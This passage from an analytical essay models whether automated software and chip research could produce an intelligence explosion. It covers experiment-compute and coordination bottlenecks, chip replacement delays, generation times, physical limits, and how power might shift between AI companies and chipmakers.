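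Getting the ratio wrong by a constant factor wouldn't affect the elasticity, but if the ratio changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, it dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

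Evidence from other research suggests something in between. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) uses US patent applications from 1968 to 2019 to estimate an elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8 between research labour and research capital, such as laboratory equipment. If the elasticity is 0.75 and experiments have two thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for OpenAI, unlimited AI labour could raise research effort only 3.4-fold. But laboratory equipment may be a poor guide to computer experiments, which researchers can often shrink.

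Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an easy way to learn more is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If they answered "hardly at all" for either one alone and "twice as fast" for both together, labour and experiments would be strong complements.

### What better chips change

A software-only scenario keeps compute fixed, so a strict limit on experiments stops it from accelerating. In a joint scenario, better chips provide more compute for experiments. Extra AI labour still doesn't speed up software research, so the sum condition no longer applies, but a similar calculation gives a new one. Whitfill and Wu don't consider this case.

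Suppose software research can grow only as fast as experiment compute, while chip research needs only AI labour. The number of chips is constant, companies promptly replace old chips, and AI does all the chip research. If hardware quality grows by 10% a year, experiment compute also grows by 10%, which supports software growth of $r_S$ times 10%. AI labour is software times compute, so it grows by $(1 + r_S)$ times 10%. That labour supports hardware growth of $r_H(1+r_S)$ times 10%. If this is more than the original 10%, both technologies accelerate, so the condition is

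$$r_H\,(1 + r_S) > 1$$

With $r_H$ at 0.6 and $r_S$ at 1, the result is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and growth accelerates. The ordinary sum would be 1.6, so the experiment limit weakens the joint loop without breaking it. In the earlier worked example, where $r_S$ is 0.7, the result is 1.02, which is so close to the threshold that acceleration would be extremely slow.

If AI does only part of the chip research, $r_H$ is multiplied by $f_H$, as before. With Davidson and colleagues' value of 5 for $r_H$ and an $r_S$ of 1, AI would have to do more than 10% of chip research, compared with 20% if software doesn't improve. The share of software research that AI does has no effect here, because experiments, rather than researchers, are scarce.

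This condition assumes that experiments compete for a company's total compute. If they also have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, better chips may not help software research. Suppose new chips double a company's compute and it doubles the size of its training runs. Each experiment now needs twice as much compute, so the company can run only as many as before. Software research doesn't benefit, and growth accelerates only if $r_H$ is above 1, in which case chip research could have accelerated alone.

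The company could instead let its largest training runs grow more slowly than its compute. With $r_H$ at 0.6 and $r_S$ at 1, the joint loop works if the training runs grow at less than a third of the rate of compute. The company would then give up some of the improvement from training bigger models. It could also learn more from small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full size were informative, it could run a thousand times as many, but Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed gain like this doesn't change whether there is an explosion. For that, researchers would have to keep finding ways to make useful experiments smaller.

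The other important assumption is that chip research needs only AI labour, but a new manufacturing process also needs test wafers. If thinking is only 60% of the inputs, as Forethought assumes, and the 0.6 for $r_H$ describes all the inputs together, the effective value drops to 0.36. The result is then 0.36 × 2 = 0.72, and growth slows. If physical tests are a strict limit, AI labour can't speed up chip research at all, and the two technologies can't accelerate together whatever their $r$ values. The loop could then continue only if a growing economy paid for more test facilities.

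| What limits research | Condition at full automation | Result with $r_S = 1$, $r_H = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| AI labour only | $r_S + r_H > 1$ | 1.6, accelerates |
| Total experiment compute, for software | $r_H(1+r_S) > 1$ | 1.2, accelerates |
| Experiments as large as training runs, which grow as fast as compute | $r_H > 1$ | 0.6, slows |
| Experiment compute for software, and a fixed supply of physical tests for chips | None | Slows |

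### Too many researchers at once

Jones's equation accounts for duplicated effort through $\lambda$, but it still implies that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. With $\lambda$ at 0.6, a billion times as many researchers would do ten years of work in 21 minutes.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. His example is a project to make a factory produce robots more cheaply. No matter how many of today's engineers join the project, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times. A good enough simulator might let them test many changes at once, but somebody has to build it first.

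Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for tools that divide up researchers' work and put the results back together. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents is one example. In his model, the amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology. Better tools raise the limit, but developing them is also research and is subject to the same limit.

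The effect on an explosion depends on how quickly these tools improve. If they improve at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual models are right. If they improve faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than the supply of researchers, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

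In the worked example, where the $r$ values are 0.7 and 0.6, 10% growth in AI labour leads to enough progress in software and chips to provide 13% more AI labour. If companies can use all 13%, the sum condition is correct. If coordination problems limit them to 11%, growth still accelerates, but more slowly. If they can use only 10%, the growth rate stays constant.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) credits Trammell with the related suggestion that a rapidly growing population of AI researchers might start with the tasks that are easiest to divide, leaving tasks that are harder and harder to share. $\lambda$ would then fall as the number of researchers rose.

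Historical estimates of $r$ can't rule this out. Trammell thinks coordination tools have usually improved fast enough that the number of researchers limited progress more than coordination did. If so, the historical data describe what happens when researchers are scarce, and with automation they no longer would be. Similarly, if a restaurant served twice as many meals after going from two cooks to four, we couldn't infer how many it would serve with four hundred.

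The estimates can still rule out software accelerating alone, since this requires $r_S$ to be at least 1 in Trammell's model too, but a value above 1 no longer shows that it can happen. The sum condition likewise becomes a minimum requirement instead of a guarantee. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but he considers the usual evidence for one incomplete, especially on timing.

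AIs that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies can start with everything the existing ones know, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to allow a large but limited one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But copies tend to make the same mistakes, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

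### Would faster chips help?

Some experiments take a long time because each calculation depends on the result of the one before. Chips that run each step faster can shorten these experiments, but having twice as many chips only lets a company run two of them side by side.

Hardware quality, measured as computing power per dollar, doesn't distinguish between these improvements. A chip with twice as many calculating units and a chip that completes each step in half the time might both count as one doubling, but only the second shortens a long chain of calculations. Processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s, and much of the progress since then has come from doing more calculations in parallel. If that continues, a high $r_H$ would overstate how much better hardware relieves this limit.

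Faster chips also don't solve the coordination problem. They let AI researchers think and exchange messages more quickly, but the researchers still need enough different things to do. Having two fields helps a little, because researchers who would duplicate each other's work on software can work on chips instead. But the joint loop also produces more researchers than the software loop alone, so it could reach the coordination limit sooner.

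Coordination is less of a problem in production than in research. Trammell points out that doubling all the inputs to production at least doubles output, because a company can build a second copy of its factory. But if two research teams discover the same algorithm, the second discovery is almost worthless. A limit on parallel research would therefore weaken the software and chip technology loops much more than the chip production loop.

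Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and a fixed time to work on it. Researchers could see when extra agents stopped helping and how far better coordination tools moved that point. The fixed time matters because a longer experiment would also use up the easy ideas, making it hard to tell whether the agents had run out of useful work or the problem had got harder.

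### Which bottlenecks the joint loop loosens

Better chips most directly relieve the bottleneck in experiment compute, leaving aside the time it takes to manufacture them. They can also make it possible to train more capable models, which helps with tasks AI can't yet do, and they can shorten long chains of calculations if they run each step faster. They do little to relieve bottlenecks in physical tests, coordination, or decisions that people choose to keep for themselves.

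Chan and colleagues report that, on current trends, new internet data will be too scarce after 2028 to keep AI improving even at today's pace. More compute can partly replace human-written text where AI can practise on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. This is easier in software research than in chip manufacturing, so more compute would probably help software research more than the chip research that supplies the compute.

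This imbalance matters because, when neither technology can accelerate alone, the joint loop needs AI to keep speeding up both kinds of research. If $r_S$ is 0.85 and slow physical tests have stopped chip research from speeding up, plentiful experiment compute won't produce a singularity.

Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration suggests how much help the software loop currently needs from chip research. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculate that, with compute and human labour fixed, progress would accelerate if each extra point on the index raised AI research productivity by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers suggest that the current figure is about 9%, though it has been rising. The software loop is therefore at about 0.6 of its threshold. If better chips help research as much as better software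 does, chip research would have to supply the other 0.4. AI would then need to do about 8% of chip research if $r_H$ is 5, but 44% if it is 0.9. The larger share would probably have to include some work that depends on physical tests.

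## How fast and how far: delays and physical limits

Even if the joint loop is strong enough to accelerate, it could, for example, show no effect for two years and then run out of improvements after a hundredfold gain. The returns to research and how much of the research AI does determine whether growth accelerates. Delays, such as the time it takes to train a model or build a factory, mostly determine how soon the acceleration shows, and physical limits determine where it stops.

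### How long each loop takes

Forethought estimates that training a new leading AI system takes about three months. Fine-tuning an existing system is much quicker.

How long better chips take to arrive depends on what has changed. When Nvidia designs a new chip for an existing manufacturing process, factories can often start printing it straight away, though they need many months to produce a large stock. When ASML improves its machines, it has to build the new ones and install them in factories before they can print any chips. Inventing a new kind of machine takes far longer. Ord thinks a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the smallest circuits on today's chips, would take decades.

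New chip factories take years to reach full production. TSMC announced in 2020 that it would build in Arizona, and its first factory there was still increasing production in July 2026, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). TSMC planned to start moving equipment into the second factory in the last quarter of 2026, and GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) gives a volume production target of the second half of 2027. So even a finished building needs roughly another year before it makes many chips. TSMC began work on a fifth factory on 4 December 2026 and hasn't announced a production date.

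Forethought doesn't expect each loop to move at the pace of its slowest part. Companies would automate the quickest parts first, and the resulting AI could help shorten the longer delays, for example by inventing faster ways to build factories.

### New chips have to replace old ones

Unlike better software, a better chip design improves only new chips, so compute lags behind hardware quality.

Suppose a company owns 100 chips that each do one unit of work. Every year it buys 30 chips and scraps its 30 oldest, which is about the replacement rate in GATE. Then a new design doubles the work each new chip can do.

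| Years after the new design | Old chips | New chips | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 70 | 30 | 130 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 160 |
| 3 | 10 | 90 | 190 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | 200 |

Hardware quality doubles at the start, but compute takes more than three years to double. If the company kept its old chips running, compute would rise from 100 to 160 after one year. But half of that gain would come from owning more chips, since 30 extra chips of the old design would have brought the total to 130.

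The gap between the company's newest chip and its average chip grows as chips improve faster. If new chips improve by 37% a year, as in Davidson and colleagues' calibration, the average chip is about 60% as good as the newest. If new chips doubled in quality every three months, the average would be about a tenth as good.

Replacing chips slowly delays the start of the acceleration but doesn't change the threshold for it, because a steady rate of improvement eventually reaches all the chips in use. The earlier calculations assumed prompt replacement, so their timelines are too short.

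### Accelerating growth without a singularity

The joint model's equations are continuous, so each improvement speeds up research immediately. Ord asks what changes if each cycle of the feedback loop takes time, which he calls the generation time.

Each trip adds only a finite improvement, so a singularity would require infinitely many trips before a finite date. If every trip takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can fit before that date, so there is no singularity, however large the improvements are.

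For example, suppose each trip takes exactly a month. The first doubles the technology, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 16 and the fourth by 256. The doubling time halves every month, which looks like the approach to a singularity, but after a year the technology would have doubled 4,095 times, which is a huge but finite improvement.

Ord proves that a singularity requires both generation times that shrink quickly enough to have a finite sum and improvements that add up to an infinite total. For example, if each generation took half as long as the last, the technology could reach infinity in a finite time even if each generation added only the same small amount.

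In Ord's version of Solomonoff's series, each doubling of chip speed takes half as long as the last, so speed would grow without limit within a finite time. If no doubling could take less than six months, a figure chosen here for illustration, speed would eventually just double every six months.

| Doubling | Finished without a minimum | Finished with a six-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year 2 | Year 2 |
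| 2 | Year 3 | Year 3 |
| 3 | Year 3.5 | Year 3.5 |
| 4 | Year 3.75 | Year 4 |
| 5 | Year 3.875 | Year 4.5 |
| 6 | Year 3.94 | Year 5 |
| Infinitely many | Year 4 | Never |

The two paths are identical for three and a half years. With the minimum, growth then becomes exponential, and chips get four times as fast every year. After ten years they are about 65,000 times as fast as at the start.

This assumes that each generation of chips is only twice as fast as the last. But faster AI researchers could do more work during each six-month wait, so the gains might get bigger. Growth would then keep accelerating, but there would still be no singularity. Ord finds a constant proportional gain quite plausible. With a constant gain, growth would accelerate while AI shortened the loop, continue at a fast exponential rate once the loop couldn't get any shorter, and level off as the technology approached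 its limits.

Ord's result mainly corrects the last part of a continuous model's path, where doublings become shorter than the time it takes to make anything. Davidson and colleagues' simulation reaches a singularity in about six years, so their model must stop being accurate by then.

With a fixed generation time, there is still a threshold of returns above which growth accelerates. The continuous equations are a reasonable guide while doublings take much longer than one cycle of the feedback loop. A three-month training run makes little difference when AI labour doubles every two years, but a large one when it doubles every month.

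Progress could be fast even without a singularity. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade.

### Training can get shorter more easily than manufacturing

Software developers can use some of their progress to shorten training. If a new algorithm halves the computing needed to train a model, a company can train the same model in half the time instead of training a better one.

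Davidson and Houlden test how much training time would slow a software explosion. Their rough median guess is that software has to double about five times before its rate of progress doubles. If training also has to become twice as fast, that takes one more doubling, for a total of six. Their forecasts barely change, and they still give about a 60% chance that fully automated research would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten.

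Chip companies can't make the same trade so easily. Doubling the amount of calculation a chip can do doesn't halve the time it takes to manufacture. AI might speed up manufacturing, but that would require separate improvements to machines and processes. A minimum generation time is therefore likely to affect the hardware half of the joint loop first.

### When the acceleration would show

Suppose AI doubled the pace of chip research tomorrow. The first better designs might be ready in a year, and factories might need another nine months to make them in large numbers. Compute would therefore keep growing at its previous rate for almost two years, then speed up gradually as companies replaced their old chips.

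A new training method can raise progress to a faster, steady rate without starting a loop that keeps accelerating it. In April 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about 90% faster, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and companies' growing use of reinforcement learning.

Ord suggests that AI companies report their generation times, especially for the main phase of training and for reinforcement learning. For a joint loop, it would also help to know how long chip companies take to turn a new idea into a large stock of chips. A fall in that time would give an earlier warning than the growth of compute.

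### How much room is left

Forethought estimates how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits. It measures this distance in factors of ten, so 6 means a millionfold improvement.

| Loop | Room in factors of ten | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 12 | The efficiency of human learning, plus a guess about what is possible beyond it |
| Chip technology | About 6 | The minimum energy that ordinary computing needs |
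| Chip production | About 5 | The energy that people could capture on Earth |

Software and chip technology together have room to improve by about 18 factors of ten. Adding production on Earth raises the total to 23, and capturing all the sun's energy would add another 9. Forethought's summary gives 13 for software instead of 12, but this tenfold difference is small compared with the uncertainty.

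If capabilities keep rising with effective compute as they have in the past, Forethought estimates that software has room for about four jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and that chip technology would add about two more.

The software estimate starts by comparing AI training to human learning. If a brain does the equivalent of $10^{15}$ calculations a second, it does about $10^{24}$ in thirty years. Forethought assumes that training the first AI as good as top human experts would take $10^{29}$ calculations, or $10^5$ times as many. It then allows another factor of $10^7$ for improvements beyond the brain.

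Davidson and Houlden later assumed $10^{28}$ and gave a range of 6 to 16 for the whole distance. They list several ways to learn more efficiently than a person, the largest of which is to use more data. They estimate that a brain has about $10^{14}$ connections but takes in only about $10^9$ pieces of data in thirty years. If the rules for language models applied to brains, much more data could make learning 10 to 100,000 times as efficient. Other gains might come from better teaching material, better learning algorithms and AI systems that share what they know directly.

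Multiplying all these gains gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude beyond human learning. Davidson and Houlden lowered the upper end to 10 because some gains might overlap. They admit that this part involves a fair amount of guesswork and that the total would far exceed any efficiency gain seen so far. The best example they cite is a hundredfold gain over three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2.

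New figures from Anthropic suggest that the gap between AI and human learning may be smaller than either estimate assumes. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than $10^{26}$ calculations. If a model trained with $10^{26}$ could replace top human researchers, the gap would be only two factors of ten, and Forethought's total for software would drop from 12 to 9. But the first AI able to do this may need more compute. Vladimir Nesov noted in a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models, so the largest may have used more.

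The limit for chips looks firmer than the limit for algorithms because physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, known as Landauer's limit. Chips could become about a million times more energy-efficient before reaching it, but current chip technology allows only about a hundredfold improvement, and the rest would require new kinds of chips. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might eventually allow gains beyond this limit.

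Energy is also only part of the cost of computing, so a chip that used a millionth of the energy but was still expensive to make wouldn't be a millionfold improvement in hardware quality.

### Acceleration would stop well before the limits

In Davidson and Houlden's model, returns fall steadily as software approaches its ceiling, so acceleration can end early. In the middle case, the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude above the starting efficiency. $r_S$ starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling on a log scale, when software is about 70 times as efficient as at the start.

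The same assumption gives a rough answer for the joint loop. Suppose $r_S$ starts at 0.7 and $r_H$ at 0.6, as in the earlier example, and they fall steadily to zero at Forethought's limits of 12 factors of ten in software and 6 in chips. Their sum drops below 1 after about two factors of ten in software and slightly less than two in chips. By then AI labour has grown several thousandfold, but most of the 18 factors of ten remain.

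Higher starting returns would make the acceleration last much longer. If $r_H$ started at 5, it would stay above 1 until chips had gone through almost five of their six tenfold improvements.

### The likely course of each scenario

A software-only explosion would start soonest and could be the most sudden. Most of it might happen within a year. With compute fixed, progress would then slow as good ideas became scarce.

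A hardware-only explosion would be slower and less smooth, because compute would rise in steps as each new generation of chips arrived. At first, it might look like Moore's law with slightly shorter gaps between generations. It could stall after about a hundredfold improvement if current chip technology reached its limits before a replacement was ready.

A joint explosion would probably look like a software-only one at first, even if AI took over both kinds of research on the same day, because companies could train several new models before the first large delivery of better chips. Forethought describes a "bumpy" scenario in which software rapidly improves about a thousandfold and then slows. Explosions involving chips start later and fairly slowly, but eventually become extremely fast.

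During the slowdown, AI companies would have a thousand times as much AI labour as before but fewer good software ideas to apply it to, so they could put more of it into chip research. Forethought expects them to start with new designs that existing factories can make, because these have the shortest delays.

The first better chips would then restart software progress. If $r_S$ has fallen to 0.5, each doubling of compute eventually leads to one extra doubling of software, and together they quadruple AI labour. Whether progress keeps accelerating after that depends on whether the sum condition holds at the lower returns that remain after the software burst.

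A bigger burst might leave no visible pause. In Forethought's "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI speeds up chipmaking and factory construction so much that the other loops take over before software slows down. This seems hard to reconcile with the years that factories now take, unless AI finds very different ways to make chips. To argue that such methods might exist, Forethought notes that fruit flies can double their numbers, and therefore their total brainpower, within days, though it acknowledges that their brains are much less flexible than computer chips.

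### Who would hold power

Forethought thinks that if a single company got far enough ahead, it could end up with the power that a software-only explosion gives to the owners of chips and algorithms.

In a joint explosion, these owners would still control the AI, but chip companies and the countries that host them would have indirect influence because they supply each new generation of chips. Mining, construction and energy companies would gain influence too if robots also built the factories. Forethought thinks authoritarian countries might have an advantage in that case if they could expand their industry faster.

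Forethought doesn't consider a hardware-only explosion separately. By the same reasoning, such an explosion would give chip designers and manufacturers the strongest position, since nobody could get ahead through better software.

Chip shortages in 2026 support the idea that the supply chain has leverage, since any of several suppliers could hold up a joint explosion. At the ceremony for TSMC's fifth Arizona factory, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told customers that there were no extra wafers, the silicon discs used to make chips. *'Remember his face'* (Shilov, 2026) reports that he blamed a shortage of chipmaking tools, in front of the heads of ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials. Broadcom, which designs AI chips, also faces limited supplies of optical components and circuit boards, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity*.

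But being able to hold up production doesn't necessarily bring a share of the AI. Nvidia and Apple still take most of TSMC's advanced manufacturing and packaging capacity, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). Some of the unmet demand has gone to other manufacturers and packaging firms, according to *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026). That spreads the business more widely, but the companies that get the finished chips can still run the most AI.

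The shortage also makes chip research more valuable. When a company can't get more wafers, it can increase its compute only by getting more computing power from each one.

Export controls would have different effects in a software explosion and a joint hardware and software explosion. A ban on selling new chips to a country would do little during a software explosion that lasted a few months, because the chips already in place would matter most. In a joint explosion, the same ban could deny the country every later generation of chips. Limits on exporting chipmaking machines would take longer to work but would make it harder for the country to produce its own replacements. A rule against renting chips in foreign data centres could matter even in a software explosion, because it would cut off access to chips that already exist.

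Controls on chips would be less effective if training a dangerous model took relatively little compute. backslashN worries that Anthropic's figures show this is already close to true, which would weaken international agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips. However, a company would still need a lot of chips to run millions of AI researchers.

The balance of power could also change partway through. In the bumpy scenario, AI companies would gain power during the software burst and then need chipmakers' help to continue. Chipmakers and their governments would have time to bargain. In the rapid scenario, chipmakers and governments might have only months, and the AI companies might already be using their AI to look for ways to make chips without the chipmakers.
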